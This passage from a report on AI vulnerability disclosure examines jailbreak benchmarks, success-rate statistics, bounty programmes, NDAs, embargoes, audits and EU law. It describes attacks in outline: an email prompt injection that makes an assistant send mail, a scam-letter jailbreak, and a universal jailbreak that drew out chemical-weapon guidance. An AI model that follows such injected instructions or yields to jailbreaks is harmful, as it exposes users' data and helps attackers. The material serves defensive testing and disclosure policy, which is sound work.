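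Goel and colleagues say the results also depend critically on the choice of tactics. Two tactics lowered the scores most, while another had almost no effect. Because the benchmark gives every tactic equal weight, adding weak ones makes every system look more resistant. Goel and colleagues also say that the grades do not assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

The judge was less accurate than FAR.AI's. It passed 17.1% of the harmful answers in a labelled sample and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the acceptable ones. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* grades a system "Fair" if between 23.1% and 46.3% of its answers are violating. If the judge's false-alarm rate applied everywhere, even a perfectly safe system would be graded no better than "Fair". Three systems earned "Very Good" when tested without attacks, so the rate must vary between systems, between kinds of prompt,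 or both. If the judge raises more false alarms on disguised prompts than on plain ones, part of the Resilience Gap comes from the judge's errors.

A buyer couldn't have used the results anyway, because MLCommons lists the models only as "De-Identified System 1" to "De-Identified System 39".

| Version | Date | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | October 2025 | A test method, with anonymous results for 39 text models and five models that also read images |
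| 0.7 | February 2026 | A classification of attacks by how they manipulate the model, without new results |
| 1.0 | October 2026 | A test with representative attacks from each category in MLCommons' classification |

With version 0.7, MLCommons tried to solve the problem of testers using different collections of attacks. Its classification assigns each attack to exactly one category, which could also help settle whether two testers mean the same technique.

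MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, with named results and more kinds of input, but *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) covers only single-message text attacks. It aims to separate a system's robustness from variation in the judge, which was a weakness of version 0.5. It also leaves out tool-using systems and extraction of system prompts, so the insurer could use it to compare the models behind two assistants but not the assistants themselves.

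### One status, two kinds of evidence

Larkfield published the status "no success observed in the stated test" for the scam-letter jailbreak after 6,000 adaptive attempts with 1,200 wordings. At Brindle, one tester spent an afternoon rewording the attack and made 60 attempts, none of which succeeded. Brindle can truthfully publish the same status.

If 1% of possible wordings worked, Brindle's test would have a 55% chance of finding none of them, while Larkfield's would almost certainly find at least one. A buyer who saw only the status would consider the two products equal.

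Successful attacks can require very different amounts of effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about universal jailbreaks, Davies reports that testers broke every system they examined, but the time they needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. A customer who read only the status would have seen "success observed" throughout and missed a large improvement.

### When better testing looks worse

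The comparison is more misleading for the email attack. Larkfield's testers succeeded in nine of 2,000 attempts, so its status is "success observed". Brindle's tester tried only 100 variations, none of which succeeded, so its status is "no success observed in the stated test", which makes Brindle look safer than Larkfield.

If Brindle's product were twice as vulnerable, with 0.9% of attempts succeeding, a test of 100 independent attempts would still find no successful attacks about 40% of the time. Larkfield looks worse because it tested more and published what it found, which gives suppliers a reason to test less.

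FAR.AI's results show how large this effect can be. Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks than Gemini 3.1 Pro whenever FAR.AI used the same method on both. But random search found 63 for Grok, and the expert's combinations included 231 for Gemini, so comparing those two counts would make Gemini seem far weaker.

The head of security could correct for the difference if she had Larkfield's log. About 63% of random samples of 100 attempts from that log would contain no successes, so finding none in Brindle's smaller test does not show that Brindle is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that such corrections are often impossible afterwards unless the testers kept very detailed data. Without the log, she should not rank the two products and should ask Brindle to repeat Larkfield's test.

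### Categories or measurements?

A category is easy to use in a rule like the insurer's ban on outgoing email, because nobody has to interpret a price or a percentage. A category can also stay correct when a measurement changes, since an attack that now takes 7 hours instead of 10 minutes still works.

Categories based on a measurement can be less stable. In their appendix, Timm and colleagues call safeguards "Weak" if a universal jailbreak costs less than $500 to find, "Moderate" up to $5,000 and "Strong" above that. They calculate the cost for an attacker who tries each jailbreak on a few requests before paying for a full test, and for one who runs the full test every time.

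| Model and domain | Attacker who screens first | Attacker who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, chemical | $102 (Weak) | $719 (Moderate) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cyber | $581 (Moderate) | About $6,200 (Strong) |

The models are the same in both columns, so a buyer who required "Strong" safeguards against cyber misuse would accept or reject Gemini 3.1 Pro depending on an assumption about the attacker. The researchers found that such assumptions changed the dollar amounts but not the models' ranking, which suggests that the ranking is more reliable than the prices or the labels.

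Measurements preserve differences that categories hide, but they need precise definitions. FAR.AI reports three costs for a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5. The announcement gives $24, the average spent per jailbreak found. The appendix gives $206 for an attacker who screens first and $954 for one who doesn't. All three can be correct, but a record labeled only "cost to break" would be useless for comparison.

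Prices also go out of date for reasons unrelated to safety. FAR.AI's formula multiplies the number of attempts by the price of each one, so if a developer halved its charges, the cost of breaking its model would halve. Other measurements become outdated as attacks improve and models change. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* ranked models on 1,000 human-written prompts, but Scale AI lists it as deprecated since January 2025. Severity categories can also shift, because the baseline of the Frontier Model Forum's framework moves as models improve, according to Tom's Hardware.

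A record could contain both. The status would tell the insurer's tool how to react, and a separate block would hold a result from a common test. This example extends the illustrative fields in Larkfield's record and assumes that an industry body has published a shared test for the email attack:

```json
{
  "x_status": "success_observed",
  "x_comparison": {
    "suite": "example-email-test",
    "suite_version": "2.1",
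    "system_boundary": "whole_product",
    "attempts_per_goal": 100,
    "judge": "mail-log-rule-3",
    "goals": 200,
    "goals_reached": 24,
    "harmless_tasks": 200,
    "harmless_tasks_completed": 188,
    "tested": "2026-11-20",
    "x_expires": "2027-02-20"
  }
}
```

The suite and its version identify the attacks and the goals. A buyer's tool would rank two products only if the first five fields of `x_comparison` matched and neither result had expired. Otherwise it would show both results without ranking them. If Brindle's product let attackers reach 70 of the 200 goals under the same conditions, both products would have the status "success observed", but the head of security would have a sound reason to prefer Larkfield's. She could also check that Larkfield's product hadn't achieved its lower count by refusing ordinary work.

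The warning would remain after the comparison expired in February. If Larkfield's own testers had found more successful attacks outside the common test, they could report them without affecting the ranking. This would reduce the penalty for testing thoroughly.

The comparison would apply to the two products as their suppliers sell them. The insurer has removed the email tool from its assistant, so it might reasonably ignore this ranking and choose the product that better resists jailbreaks.

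## Who would publish the statuses, and who would check them?

Larkfield and Brindle each tested their own product, decided when to stop and chose what to publish. Larkfield tested thoroughly, published its failures and looked worse as a result. A buyer might prefer statuses from someone with a smaller stake in the results, but outsiders usually have less access to the system.

| Publisher | What it can see | What it gains from a favourable status | Who could correct it |
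|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training, its own filters and the attacks people report to it, but not each customer's tools and instructions | Sales, and fewer questions from regulators | Deployers, outside researchers, or an auditor with the test logs |
| Deployer | Its own system prompt, tools, permissions and logs, but not how the developer trained the model | Customers' trust, and a reason to keep the product running | The developer, an auditor, or a customer who finds that the attack works |
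| Independent body | Many suppliers' products, but only as deeply as each supplier allows | Little from any one status, though it may depend on suppliers for money or access | The supplier, if it shares its logs, or another tester |

An independent body is best placed to notice that one attack works on several suppliers' products. According to Carnegie Mellon University, experts at CERT/CC review each AI report they receive and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators.

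Some testers are more independent of the developer than others. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, distinguish testing by the developer itself, by testers under contract to the developer, and by people with no contract. The same organisation can do more than one kind. FAR.AI, which reported on its leaderboard that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its tests, also tests models for OpenAI before their release. A buyer should know about this relationship, though it doesn't make the result wrong. Outside testers can also be biased towards finding flaws, because breaking a model brings them more attention than reporting that it resisted.

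Anyone can write a VEX statement, so a standard wouldn't have to specify a single publisher. An independent body could publish its own results on Larkfield's product or the insurer's assistant without asking permission.

### What happens to a report of a jailbreak

Publishers can assign a status only to attacks they know about. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and Gleave argued in August 2026 that researchers who find jailbreaks often have nowhere safe to report them. Among leading developers, they found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to do so. Barton-Cooper had emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of the model giving guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Few of the vendor policies that Piao and colleagues studied accept reports of jailbreaks.

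The reporting routes that do exist often require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). To report a jailbreak concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to OpenAI or Anthropic, a researcher has to join a bounty programme and sign one. Anthropic's NDA covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. If the jailbreak also works on another company's model, the researcher may not be free to warn that company, which could then truthfully publish "not tested" for an attack that the researcher knows will work.

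Developers also grade the reports themselves. Under the terms of its bounty programme, Anthropic makes awards at its own discretion, using an internal rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise models that withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to play down a successful jailbreak. A developer that published its own statuses would have the same reason to define "success" narrowly.

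Fear of liability may also keep developers quiet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that a developer's written record of its model's risks could later help someone sue it for negligence. They infer that a developer may be better off leaving a report unanswered. The evidence for this motive is indirect, and an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered. But the concern applies especially to status records, because "success observed" is a dated admission that a plaintiff would want.

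Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise one reporting channel, which Anthropic opened after the export controls on Fable 5. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of that model through it without signing an NDA. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing and doesn't cover other kinds of harm.

### Why developers leave jailbreaks out

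Google pays researchers for reports of flaws in its AI products but excludes jailbreaks. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons:

- a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess;
- it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, and Google pays only the first person to report a flaw;
- a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and stopping them all may be infeasible.

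The first reason is persuasive for the homework tutor but not for a weapons jailbreak, where the harm falls on people outside the session. The second is the naming problem again, which a status standard would also have to solve. The third is a good argument against promising a fix, but it isn't a reason to keep customers from knowing that a particular technique works.

Google also has trouble reproducing reports, even with a clear video of what happened. Its staff can't tell whether they are making a mistake, the report is wrong, or the problem appears only once in about a hundred tries. In that last case, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 60% chance of not seeing the problem.

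Google kept the exclusion when it started a separate AI programme in October 2025. It said a reward programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", in a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, direct people to the feedback buttons inside Google's products, which record the model version and context that its safety teams need. They say the remedy for content issues is long-term safety training across the whole model.

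The model version is useful, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a technique, and they got no confirmation that anyone had received the report. They also dispute that fixes must take a long time, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Google asks for less secrecy than the NDAs they criticise. It says "we buy bugs, not silence", though it asks for time to fix a flaw before publication.

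OpenAI's public programme for safety flaws, announced in March (OpenAI, 2026), also excludes jailbreaks, although the company runs occasional private campaigns for specific harms. The public programme accepts prompt injections by outsiders that make an assistant leak data or take a harmful action, provided they work at least half the time. This threshold saves staff from investigating reports they can't reproduce, but it would exclude the email attack on Larkfield Desk, which worked in only 0.45% of attempts. Attacks that are too unreliable to earn a bounty can still be worth warning customers about.

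### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to start by publishing their grading rubrics, narrowing their NDAs and accepting reports all year. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would handle a report in four steps:

1. It takes in the report from an accredited researcher.
2. It grades the severity on a common scale, with help from specialists.
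3. It notifies every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo.
4. When the embargo ends, it helps the researcher publish, pays a bounty from a fund that the developers finance, and adds the case to its statistics.

The statistics would include how often people jailbreak each model, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long fixes take. They would help a buyer compare suppliers, but the insurer's head of security would still need a status for one attack on one product. The clearinghouse could also have a conflict of interest, because it would depend on money from the companies whose flaws it was grading.

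Longpre and 33 co-authors had called for something similar in 2025. Their paper proposes standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who follow the rules, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. If a flaw shows up in a model's answers, the report should include how often bad answers occur. FLARE-AI later put the standard report into practice.

The two proposals differ in whom they would notify before the public. The clearinghouse would notify developers and governments. As Longpre and Appel describe it, the Disclosure Coordination Center would also alert the companies that build applications on a model and those that host or distribute it. The insurer might then learn of an attack in time to switch off its email tool. But it is hard to list every company that uses a model, and even harder to keep the attack secret among all of them.

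### Does an "affected" entry help attackers?

The main objection to publishing statuses is that attackers can read them too. Suppose an attacker wants to try Attack 2026-031 on 20 customer-service assistants, with 100 emails to each. Without the statuses, he has to send 2,000 emails, and any of the 20 companies might notice. After reading Larkfield's record, he can start with companies that use Larkfield Desk. The record also lists nine successes in 2,000 attempts, which helps customers judge the status but lets him estimate how many emails he is likely to need.

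Central collections of such information are tempting targets for attackers. The EU now gathers reports of exploited software flaws on one platform, often before a fix exists, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls the result "an extraordinary target". The EU has since allowed authorities to withhold some of that information.

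How much an entry helps attackers depends on what they already know. If the technique is public and the model is open to anyone, they can test it for a few dollars, and leaderboards already show which models are weakest. An entry for a technique that only its discoverer knows is more dangerous, because it confirms that there is something to look for. Anthropic's draft severity scale reflects this difference by giving a jailbreak the full score for how easily attackers can obtain it if it is already public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A record that revealed a confidential jailbreak could therefore raise that jailbreak's severity.

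Anthropic also defends disclosing software flaws, arguing that disclosure helps the people who repair them more than the people who exploit them. This is a good argument for ClaimStore, whose supplier can replace the flawed library. It is weaker for a jailbreak that nobody knows how to stop, because disclosure then helps defenders much less. Supporters of publication have three main replies to the objection, and all three have this problem.

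An *embargo* keeps a finding private for a limited time, traditionally a few months in cybersecurity, while suppliers repair their products. When it ends, a model's supplier may have blocked only the reported prompts, and publication could lead attackers to try new wordings. If the supplier can extend the embargo until the whole technique stops working, it may never end, which would have much the same effect as the NDAs. Longpre and Appel would have the Disclosure Coordination Center set the period and help with requests to extend it. An embargo doesn't help much with an open-weight model, because people who have already downloaded it may never replace their copies.

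A supplier could instead publish a coarse record and share the details privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a similar division for NDAs, which would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms. It is hard to choose how coarse the public record should be. "Affected by a prompt injection" is true of almost every assistant, so publishing it would help neither attackers nor customers. The private details would have to reach thousands of deployers, any of whom might leak them, and an attacker could obtain them by becoming a customer.

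The remaining option is to wait to publish until there is a *mitigation*, which reduces the risk but doesn't necessarily remove the flaw. Larkfield would hardly have to wait in the case of the email attack, because customers can stop the assistant from sending email on the day they read the warning. But when a hosted model is jailbroken, a deployer can do little except take the product offline, so the supplier could postpone publication indefinitely. Anthropic's draft lists the lack of a near-term mitigation as a reason to raise a jailbreak's severity, so waiting for one would keep some of the most serious attacks hidden the longest.

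The case for prompt publication is strongest when the technique is already public or customers can act on the warning. If neither is true, delaying publication until a fixed date set by someone other than the supplier seems the least bad choice, though it would still leave customers exposed in the meantime.

### Checking somebody else's record

Larkfield's digital signature shows that Larkfield issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the test took place, and it doesn't stop Larkfield from quietly replacing an embarrassing record with a new signed one. A public log that never deletes entries would prevent such quiet replacements, because anyone could see the earlier version.

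Such a log could also expose suppliers that repeat a test and publish only the best result. Before starting a test, Larkfield would register the attack, the number of attempts, the judge and the stopping rule. If no result followed, everyone could see that it was missing.

A *sealed test set* is a collection of attacks that an independent body keeps secret until the test, so that suppliers can't train their models on it. The body can publish a hash of the collection in advance to show that it hasn't swapped the attacks afterwards. But a hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can read every attack as it arrives. Unless the developer agrees not to keep the messages and the testers trust it to comply, the set is no longer secret after its first use, and the body would need new attacks for each round. The body also can't seal an adaptive attack in advance, because the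 attacker adjusts it to the model being tested.

Auditors can also repeat the test themselves, but they need to make enough attempts. Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that the email attack works on Larkfield Desk, and the true success rate is the 0.45% that Larkfield observed. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is:

(1 − 0.0045)^300 ≈ 26%

An auditor who stopped there could easily conclude that Larkfield's warning was wrong. She would need about 665 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once.

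Checking a reassuring status takes a different calculation. Larkfield reported no successes for the scam-letter jailbreak in 6,000 attempts, so the upper bound on its success rate is about 0.05% by the rule of three. Suppose the auditor sends 500 new wordings once each and gets three scam letters. At a rate of 0.05%, she would get three or more only about 0.2% of the time, so she would suspect that the configuration, the judge or the attacks differed from Larkfield's. But Larkfield used only 1,200 wordings, five times each. If the repeats added no information, the upper bound is 0.25%. At that rate she would get three or more about 13% of the time, so her result would be compatible with an honest record. She needs the log to tell which bound applies.

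The auditor also needs access to the system that the supplier tested. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had that access when it examined the old and new safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic has since promised to share the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks so that government partners can test them independently. This is a useful precedent for access, although the partners may not publish a result for each attack.

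If the auditor and the supplier still disagree, HEX would have an independent panel settle the dispute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an appeal to an outside expert whenever a developer grades its own reports. The developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and published statistics would include the number of overrides.

The evidence needed to settle a dispute depends on what is disputed. When Anthropic said that some supposed Fable 5 outputs had come from another model, request logs might have settled the matter. Logs can't settle whether an answer gave an attacker meaningful help, because that depends on the definition of success. In such a case, the panel could publish one status for each definition. Until the panel decides, the insurer's tool should keep the alert open, because a wrong reassurance could expose customers' medical records, which is worse than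 wasting some staff time on a false warning.

### What the law requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make the model err and against attacks on confidentiality. The wording suits prompt injection and data extraction better than jailbreaks, because it refers to "unauthorised third parties" and a jailbreaker is often an authorised user. Article 15 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but not its resistance to a named attack.

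The EU postponed these duties in 2026. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, they apply from December 2, 2027 to systems whose uses are listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to those covered by product-safety laws. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

Article 55 covers developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". They must carry out and document adversarial testing, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. activeMind.legal notes that developers can rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says these duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The testing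 records could support a vulnerability status, but Article 55 doesn't require developers to produce one for customers.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in both articles and links them to the unfinished work on benchmarks and measurement methods. Without agreed methods, two companies could comply with Article 15 but have results that nobody can compare.

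The amended Act provides for outside checking. Within its area of competence, the AI Office can inspect premises, order companies to give it access to their AI systems and appoint independent auditors. An auditor with those powers could verify Larkfield's log. Companies that give the AI Office incorrect or misleading information face fines, but these fines don't cover false entries in a public status record.

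The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to requiring information about individual vulnerabilities. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that organisations that support open-source software must also report them, to the extent that they help develop the products. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. If a jailbreak has no corrective measure, the final report might never be due.

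Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, explains that the reporting duty begins when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, even through a customer's complaint or a news story. But the duty covers only real attacks. Freshfields, another law firm, says there must be reliable evidence of a malicious actor. Larkfield's nine successes in its own test would therefore not count. The reports go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team. Sorena, a compliance company, notes that manufacturers must also notify users. Such a notice would resemble an "affected" status, but the duty doesn't extend to "not affected" or "not tested". The Act's full product requirements apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

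| Law | Applies from | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | December 2027 or August 2028 | A process for making systems resilient, and a declaration of accuracy |
| AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | A process of documented testing, and reports of serious incidents to authorities |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | September 2026 | Reports to authorities about each actively exploited vulnerability, and notices to users |

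None of these provisions requires a published status for each named vulnerability. State audit laws in the US, such as Illinois's SB 315, would help only if auditors had to test named attacks on identified systems. If an auditor merely confirmed that Larkfield had followed its own safety plan, the insurer would still not know whether the email attack worked.
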